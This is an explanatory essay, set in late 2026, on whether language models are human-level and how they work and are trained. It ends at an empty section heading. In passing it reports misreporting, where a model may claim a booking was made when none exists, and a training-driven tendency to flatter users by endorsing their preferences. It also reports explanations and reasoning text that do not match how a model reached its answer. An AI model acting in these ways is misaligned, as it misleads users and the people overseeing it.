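# Are current AI systems human-level? What language models do and how their abilities compare with people's

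## The question and the words needed to discuss it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build these models and offer them to the public in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether these systems are "human-level" is disputed. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but left it to users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

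Users deciding in the autumn of 2026 had an odd piece of evidence, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked out with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had stood since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and two organisations from the Lean community certified it as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

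In the same month, people who use the current models daily were complaining about them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wrote at Thanksgiving that AIs "remain remarkably bad at" writing, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who keeps trying to get good prose out of the models and finds it very hard. In a later issue, he judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that Claude, like any language model, can still make mistakes, which is why it mattered so much that Lean could check the proof.

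These reports are more compatible than they seem, because they describe different models used under different conditions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that the public does not have. This detail emerged after the day of the announcement, when IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement named no version. Alpöge spent about six weeks on the work, steered it, and had a program that could reject any faulty step. Someone who asks a public model for a short story uses a different model, spends a few minutes, and has no program that can reject dull sentences.

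### Which people, which tasks, which conditions

"Human-level" is a comparison that leaves most of its terms unstated. Until someone states them, two people can give opposite answers about the same system and both be right.

Whether an AI system counts as human-level can depend on the reference group, meaning the people it is compared with. These might be average adults, working professionals or the best specialists. Piper set a high standard by comparing models with a published novelist. She gave them the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel from the genre's Golden Age and asked them to write what came next. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called Google's Gemini 4 Neon "great at writing", and the programmer Jeremy Howard agreed. Neither man named a standard, so we can't tell whether they have different taste from Piper, who preferred Astra for fiction, or were comparing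 the model's prose with an ordinary colleague's.

The task matters just as much, and it has to be narrower than "writing". Piper found Gemini 4 Neon and the larger Gemini 4 Carbon unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis of the results. She praised what the analysis picked out but didn't claim that it was well written. In the same sitting, she found that none of the models she tried could write good fiction.

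Conditions cover everything else: how much time and money the system may use, which tools it has, how many attempts it gets, and who helps it or checks its work. Even small differences matter. Piper noticed that models write better when she asks them to predict the next scene than when she asks them to write it, a sensitivity to wording that few human authors would share. It is harder to separate the system's ability from the human help it receives. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a survey of that month's results, observed that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The Riemann proof is strong evidence about what an expert and Claude can do together in six weeks, but weaker evidence about what Claude would do if someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis and gave it no further help.

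Some claims do specify most of the terms. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar, game-like environments. Kamradt said that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient action in 96% of the levels and so effectively reached human-level performance on that test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Kamradt thus specified a system, a set of tasks, a measure and a comparison with real people. Readers still need to know who those people were and what software surrounded the model during the test. The claim also covers only one test, so it doesn't show that Astra is human-level at other tasks, such as planning a wedding.

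### The basic vocabulary

A *neural network* is a program made of many small, connected arithmetic units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next units. Postal sorting machines use neural networks to read handwritten postcodes, without anyone writing rules for what each digit looks like. The numbers going in describe how dark each dot of the picture is, and the numbers coming out give a score to each possible digit.

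The *weights* are the numbers that the units multiply by. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed and determine how the network responds. A large model has many billions of weights. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, adapt it and run it. Nvidia plans to publish the weights of its Nemotron 4 family from early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and customers send requests to the companies' computers.

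A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to answer requests. The suggested words above a phone's keyboard often come from a very small language model.

The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and each is a word or part of a word. "Trip" might be one token and "unbookable" three. Most people encounter tokens as a unit of billing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens, which the customer sends, and $40 per million output tokens, which the model writes. A thousand-token question with a thousand-token answer therefore costs just under five cents.

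The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts to write. In casual use the word means the question a person types, but the prompt usually also contains instructions from the developer, the conversation so far and any attached files. If someone pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks for a polite reply, both the letter and the request are part of the prompt.

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives that model's window as 1 million tokens. That is about 750,000 English words, more than *War and Peace*, at the usual rough conversion of three-quarters of a word per token. A document outside the window does not affect the answer until the user or software puts it back in.

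An *agent* is a model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a search engine or a web browser, sees the result, and decides what to do next. A common example is a shopping agent, which compares prices and fills a basket. Mowshowitz reports that this kind of commerce increased 80-fold over three months, from a tiny base. Agents can also direct other agents, called subagents. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop.

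The software that runs the loop is called the *harness*. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and it can greatly affect how well the model performs. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scores 12.8% on SWE-sweep, a software engineering test, with a harness called mini-SWE, and 39.0% with Google's own harness, Antigravity. Both figures come from Google, which has an interest in selling Antigravity, but any agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Developers work on the two separately. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, to make the agent faster at operating a computer.

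SWE-sweep is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Two benchmarks with similar labels can give quite different impressions of the same system. Anthropic lists both FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 under coding by agents, but its figures for November 2026 show Fable 5.2 scoring 49.1% on the first at its "xhigh" effort setting and 69.9% on the second at its highest available setting. Comparing either score with people's performance requires giving people the same tasks.

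### Model, product and agent

Newcomers often use "ChatGPT", "the model" and "the AI" to mean the same thing, partly because some products and models share a name. ChatGPT is a product and GPT-6.2 Astra is a model, but Claude and Gemini are each the name of both a product and a family of models.

Suppose somebody types: "Book me three nights in Lisbon in March, flying from Manchester, for under £600."

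The model interprets the request and writes the reply. It can work out that the budget probably has to cover both flights and hotel, and it can draft a sensible plan. On its own, it can only produce text. It can't look up today's fares, so any price it gives comes from its training and may be years out of date. It can also write "your hotel is booked" when no booking exists.

The product is the service the traveller signs in to, such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app. It adds the date to the prompt, and perhaps a note from an earlier conversation that this traveller hates early flights. It offers web search, so the reply can include this morning's fares, with links. It also applies the company's rules and chooses which model answers. In a plain chat, the traveller still has to make the booking.

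If the product lets the model act, the traveller is using an agent. Through its harness, the model opens the airline's website, enters the dates, finds that the fare has risen since the search and tries a Thursday departure instead. A sensibly designed harness stops before the payment page and waits for the traveller's approval.

When the trip goes wrong, any of these parts could be at fault. The model may have misread "three nights", the product may have passed the request to a smaller and cheaper model, or the harness may have cut off the web page just before the line about baggage fees. The traveller sees a bad booking and concludes that AI can't book a trip, but the model may be capable of it even if that product wasn't that day.

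The model behind a product also changes, sometimes without much notice. Google's search engine has an AI Mode that uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen by default, and since 4 December 2026 paying subscribers have been able to switch it to Neon or Carbon, according to Elbadil's *جوجل تتيح نموذج "جيمناي ٤ نيون" ضمن خصائص البحث الذكي* (2026). In most Claude applications, a question to Fable 5.2 that triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one that triggers the biology safeguards goes to Opus 5. So a biologist and a novelist who both believe they are judging Fable can be judging different models. One company's models can also be based on another's. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes a partnership under which Apple will base its future models on Google's Gemini.

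As of December 2026, the leading models, as their developers describe them, come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.2 its most capable generally available model for technical fields and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Gemini 4 Carbon "our most powerful model" and places Neon between Carbon and the small, fast Hydrogen.

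All three companies sell a top model but steer ordinary work towards a cheaper or quicker one. Anthropic does so even though Fable beats Opus 5.5 on nearly every test the company ran, as Mediasat notes. A further step up, Claude Mythos 5.2, runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without the blocks on high-risk requests, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to get, since subscribers on several paid plans have it in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The records set by top models and the experience of casual users are therefore poor guides to each other.

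### Human-level, human-like and conscious

"Human-level" describes how well a system performs a task, while "human-like" describes how it performs the task. A pocket calculator is far above human level at long division, but it doesn't divide the way a person does. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, had the opposite combination. It turned people's sentences back into questions, and some users felt they were talking to a good listener, although the program could do almost nothing else.

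The Riemann proof is more like the calculator. No mathematician would set out to write a proof of 17 million lines, and IBTimes Australia reported that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said no human yet fully understands the argument. VentureBeat mentions a later rewrite of roughly 76,000 lines. Someone who thinks "human-level" requires working the way people do will give this proof less credit than someone who asks only whether the theorem now has a correct proof. Both positions are coherent, but they answer different questions, and saying which question is meant avoids a good deal of argument.

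Consciousness is a separate question from ability. A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. A mouse very probably feels pain, but it cannot read or write. Finding out whether Claude has experiences would not change its score on any benchmark.

People who work with agents sometimes still find it useful to think of them as persons. One user quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz advises imagining that you have just woken up with no memory, and asking what information and tools you would need to do the task. Mowshowitz agrees in practice, if not in theory. This is good advice for writing prompts, because a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context window cannot affect the answer. You can follow it without taking a view on whether the agent has experiences.

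## How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model takes in the text so far and gives a score to every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This loop produces a chatbot's whole answer, whatever its length.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a model as it completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It correctly continued with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the link between Dallas and Austin has to come from inside the model.

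### Splitting the text into tokens

A separate program, the *tokenizer*, cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the model's *vocabulary*. Recent models typically have vocabularies of a hundred thousand entries or more. Nearly every word in the Dallas sentence is common enough to have its own entry, so the model receives about ten numbers, one for each of the nine words and one for the colon. Both occurrences of "the" get the same number.

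No list of whole words could cover all text, because people keep inventing new ones. The usual solution is byte-pair encoding, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. In essence, the method starts with a list of single characters, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text, and adds that pair to the list as a new token. It then repeats the search with the longer list. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and "th" and "e" into "the". After enough rounds, common words are single tokens, while rare words are still split into several.

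Developers do this on different samples, so their models split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens in the model Fuyu and 9 in early versions of Meta's Llama. A price per million tokens or a context window of a million tokens therefore covers somewhat different amounts of text at different companies.

### Attention and layers

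The number for "Dallas" is only the token's place in the list and carries no information about the city. The model uses it to look up the token's *embedding*, a set of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. Training sets the embeddings so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar ones, which puts "Dallas" closer to "Houston" than to "because". The model also uses the order of the tokens, which it needs to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

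Each of the ten positions now has its own list of numbers, which the model updates through a stack of layers, often dozens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this list as a memory that all the layers share. At the start, each list holds little more than which token is at its position. By the last layer, the list at the final position holds what the model needs to score candidates for the next token.

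Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from other positions, and then a small neural network called the *multi-layer perceptron* processes the result at each position separately. Researchers at Google introduced this design, the *transformer*, in 2017, and most language models still use it.

Attention works by matching. From its current list, every position computes three shorter lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query stands roughly for what would be useful at this position, the key for what this position has to offer, and the value for the information it passes on. To update the last position, "is", the model multiplies its query by the key of each position, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. The model converts the totals into shares that add up to 1, then mixes the values in those proportions. If "capital"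 gets a share of 0.5, "Dallas" 0.3 and the other positions 0.2 between them, half of the mixture that "is" receives comes from "capital". (The shares here are invented.)

A layer does this many times in parallel with different weights, so one position can collect several kinds of information. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the numbers at "Dallas" are the same whether the next word is "is" or "has". In the cases that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the last position often collected the relevant information from earlier tokens during the first layers, and most of the remaining computation then happened at that position.

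### From scores to text

After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the last position by one more table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The function exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and Σⱼ is the sum over every token in the vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, a setting that the developer or sometimes the customer chooses.

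Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Austin", "Houston" and "Sacramento", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the formula first halves the scores to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 12.2, 4.5 and 1.6, so the probabilities are closer together.

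| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Houston | 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Sacramento | 1 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but not the order of the tokens. If "Austin" scores two points higher than "Houston", it is 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 2.7 times as likely at 2. Attention also uses softmax, to turn its matching totals into shares.

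Software now draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "Austin", the text is eleven tokens long, and the model runs again to score the tokens that might come next, such as a full stop. The loop ends when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or when it reaches a length limit. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The software can reuse the results for earlier positions instead of recomputing them each round, because they never depend on later positions.

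The random draw is the main reason the same question can get different answers, and the chance of drawing at least one less likely token grows with the length of the answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, only about 37% of 100-token answers will use it every time. One unusual draw also affects everything after it. Once "Houston" is in the text, the model scores the next token as a continuation of a sentence that names Houston as the capital, and it may well go on to describe Houston's capitol building.

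Setting the temperature to 0, which by convention means always taking the top token, should remove the variation. But the models that companies offer over the internet can still give different outputs, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Tiny differences in how computers round numbers can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Customers also can't always choose the temperature; Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a customer sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

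A single answer is therefore only one sample of the answers a model could give, which matters when comparing models with people. If a model gets a question right 87% of the time, about one in eight users who ask it will get a wrong answer. A genuine screenshot of that answer shows that the model can make the mistake, but it is weak evidence of how often.

### Why text outside the context window does not exist for the model

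Text outside the context window has no effect on the answer. When the start of a long conversation no longer fits, it doesn't occupy any position, so attention has no key to match and no value to copy from it. The model doesn't keep even the vague sense that a person may have of a half-forgotten meeting. A chatbot that seems to remember earlier conversations is therefore relying on notes in its prompt.

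Text inside the context window can affect the answer, but the model may not use it reliably. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested this by giving 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asking how many items there were. Among models with a clear limit, the median model lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Between the earliest and latest groups of models, the typical context window grew about 80-fold, while the typical counting limit rose only 1.6-fold.

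Many models produce *reasoning text*, or intermediate working, before an answer. Across 77 models that the researchers tested with and without it, reasoning text did not raise the median but used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note such as "37 so far" doesn't help when nothing marks which item was the 37th. A person with a pencil can tick that item. Two of the models could not copy the string into a tool without errors once it passed a few hundred items, so using a program to count helps only if the program gets the original text directly.

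Dai and Fan's results are a good reason not to treat the size of a context window as a measure of how much a model can keep track of. But few people need to count four hundred identical letters, and Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting matters for longer, more useful work.

### Why counting letters is awkward

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the app could now count the "r"s in "strawberry". A journalist then tested it with GPT-5.5 for an article in TechRadar (2026). It answered correctly for "strawberry" but found two "r"s in "cranberry", which has three. The journalist suspected a special fix for the famous word. The test can't establish that, because each word was tried only once and a model's answer can vary from one try to the next. It also predates GPT-6. Still, a ten-year-old would be unlikely to get either word wrong, and the way language models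 turn prompts into answers helps explain why they might.

A person can count the r's in "strawberry" by looking at the letters, but a model may receive the word as two tokens, "straw" and "berry", each represented by a number that doesn't show its spelling. To answer, the model must have learned from its training text which letters these tokens contain, much as it learned that Dallas is in Texas.

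Models do learn a good deal about the letters in words. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 models with published weights, ranging in size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They put a word into a sentence that asked nothing about spelling, took the model's internal numbers at that word, and trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict facts about the word's letters from those numbers. In all 16 models, the probe identified the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than guesses based on features such as the word's length. About 70% of that advantage was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

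Finding where the counting goes wrong is harder. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small models of 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word, without letting them write out any steps. The right answer was always one, two or three, and the models did about as well as random guessing. Probes still seemed to find the correct count in the early and middle layers, but the last layers seemed to suppress it.

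Acharya and colleagues are more cautious about such probes. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that appears to read a letter count may only be detecting the word's length. They had to redesign the task to remove such shortcuts before they could measure counting properly. It is therefore unclear whether the small models had the right count and lost it, or only ever had a rough clue.

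How a word splits into tokens seems to affect how well a model counts its characters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models of 2 to 32 billion weights to count the characters in a word. Without reasoning text, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that were a single token and 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. With reasoning text, it fell from 100% to 75%, though the set of models differed slightly between the two modes. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length may explain some or all of these drops.

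A better test is their comparison of English words with random strings of the same length, which split into smaller pieces, so each token holds fewer letters. Of the 197 comparisons across six tasks, only 25 showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. This is what we'd expect if tokens obscure letters. If models simply did better with familiar words, the English words would have been easier.

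Tokens explain only part of these errors. *CharBench* (2025), an earlier test of character tasks, found that counting accuracy depended much more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word split into tokens. This fits with Dai and Fan's results, where models miscounted items that were visible to them. A model asked about "strawberry" has to recover letters that its input doesn't show and then count them, and it can make a mistake at either step.

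Spelling the word out helps with the first step. If the text contains "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter is usually its own token, and attention can use each one. The user can type the word that way, or the model can spell it out in its reasoning text. A model that can run code can also pass the word to a program.

### What researchers have found inside models

The account so far describes how the parts fit together, but not how a particular model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". A developer can print out every weight and intermediate number and still not know, because the numbers are unlabeled and a single unit typically responds to many unrelated things.

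Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by building a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The stand-in replaces the multi-layer perceptrons with a component that does roughly the same job using 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas". The researchers can then trace which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to an answer. Because the stand-in might work differently from the original model, they also turn particular features up or down in the original and check whether its answer changes as expected.

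In the Dallas sentence, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "capital" features to make "Austin" a more likely output. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" instead, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step. A direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", more like a memorised association, also contributed to the answer.

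Rhyming is a stricter test of whether a model calculates anything beyond the next token. The researchers gave Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a word of their own at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the planning.

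Haiku used a less familiar method to add 36 and 59, running two calculations in parallel. One gave a rough total near 92, and the other gave the last digit, 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no sign that it had used that method.

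Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums from explanations that people have written, but learns to do sums in a separate process. A tidy explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence about how it reached the answer, though people's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too.

They also found a likely cause of some invented facts. Haiku had features for being unable to answer, which were active by default but suppressed by familiar names. The model had no information on the name Michael Batkin, and it declined to say which sport he played. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar name had apparently weakened the default refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed.

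In more recent work, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues look for words that are active inside a model but may never appear in its answer. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect the scores the model gives to tokens it might write at that point or later. They average these estimates over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one text. For any position and layer, the lens then gives a ranked list of words that the activity there tends to make more likely.

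The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote the numbers as usual, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next token instead. It showed similar unwritten words when a model read buggy code or search results that contained a hidden attack.

With this activity suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar don't depend on it either. The same model may therefore use quite different mechanisms for a short, ordinary conversation than for a hard problem.

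The lens detects only ideas that match a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers call it imperfect and incomplete. They were also studying models made by their employer, Anthropic, although Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. The researchers borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. According to the Hugging Face explainer, the findings don't settle that question.

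Each run of a language model produces scores for one next token and nothing else, so the common remark that it "only predicts the next word" describes the output accurately, apart from the difference between words and tokens. The remark is misleading if "only" suggests that the calculation takes no account of later words. In the rhyming example, the best next word depended on the word at the end of the line. But these results don't show that models generally plan and reason the way people do. Haiku used a shortcut alongside the step through Texas, and its method of addition differs from the one usually taught in schools.

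Most of what happens inside a model remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases their explanations capture a small fraction of the mechanism. Their method also takes the attention shares as given, so it can't explain why a position drew on one earlier token rather than another. Also, a model may not use the information that researchers find inside it. Dai and Fan could read a running count from the internal numbers of six open models at every depth they checked. When they changed that count at the last position, the models nearly always gave the same answer as before.

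## How training turns a text predictor into an assistant that reasons and acts

A model's weights start as random numbers, so at first the model writes gibberish. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, teaches it to predict text. *Post-training*, which covers everything after that, teaches it to answer requests and, more recently, to work through long problems and use tools.

### Pretraining

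Pretraining uses more text than any person could read. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17,000 years to finish one trillion.

At each position in the text, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The *loss* at that position is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. The average over a text of N tokens is:

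L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it from the earlier tokens. If the right token had a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the average loss, so an average loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as an even choice among four tokens.

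The software then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on many batches of text. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Encoding some geography in the weights makes it easier to complete a sentence about the state containing Dallas, so lowering the loss can produce knowledge that nobody set out to teach.

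The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is "What is the capital of Texas?", it may answer or add more quiz questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. It can also pick up a task from its prompt. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3 could do this from a few examples.

In that post of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity, or average loss, of the company's base models over time. OpenAI measures it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer.

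| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first, assuming natural logarithms. Small steps compound across tokens, so a drop of 0.15 per token makes a 100-token passage about three million times as probable.

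Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began after the upgrade to the model at about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows lower perplexity caused the jump, because everything else was improving too. He also points out that the figure hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison, but OpenAI itself notes that reasoning text greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

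### Learning from example answers and preferences

Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI already had a method for turning a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, many of which its customers had sent. It then trained the model on about 13,000 requests paired with such answers. During this *fine-tuning*, the model still predicts the next token, but a helpful answer always follows the request, so the model learns to answer a question rather than add more questions.

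Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer and to score them accordingly. The last step was *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earn higher scores more likely. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and software adjusted the language model's weights, all without a person having to read the answers.

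The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. This stage of training uses far less data than pretraining, which suggests that it mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

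The reward measures approval, and people can approve of a wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. If raters like agreement, a model can learn to agree. In 2026, Nature reported on an informal analysis that retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models. Nearly half had largely disappeared in newer models, but the tendency to endorse users' preferences had grown stronger, according to UA.News. The analysis doesn't show that preference training caused this increase.

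Preference training may also explain some of the prose that people complain about. thezvi reports that Kelsey Piper got better fiction by asking models to predict a scene than by asking them to write one, and that she thinks the word "write" cues their usual mannerisms. Predicting a scene is closer to what models do in pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

For a maths problem with a known answer, a program can replace the reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied this method to a base model that had not trained on example answers.

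For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with some working before the final result. A program rewarded correct results and the required layout. It checked maths answers against the known solution and ran code on test cases. The software then compared each reward with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. A positive Aᵢ makes that answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an Aᵢ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

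The training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step the model answered 32 questions about 16 times each, which comes to about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. During training, its written reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

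Reasoning text helps partly because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more calculation. Each step it writes also becomes input for later tokens, which keeps intermediate results available. Longer reasoning is slower and more expensive. Companies usually bill reasoning text as output, so 10,000 tokens of it from Claude Fable 5.2 cost 40 cents, not counting the answer. DeepSeek's model sometimes reasoned at length about simple questions, although UA.News reports that newer models have largely stopped overcomplicating easy maths.

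The reasoning text isn't necessarily a faithful account of how the model got its answer. The reward depended on the result and the layout, so a misleading step that led to the right number received the same reward as a faithful one. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read but performance fell slightly.

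### Why maths and code can be trained harder than taste

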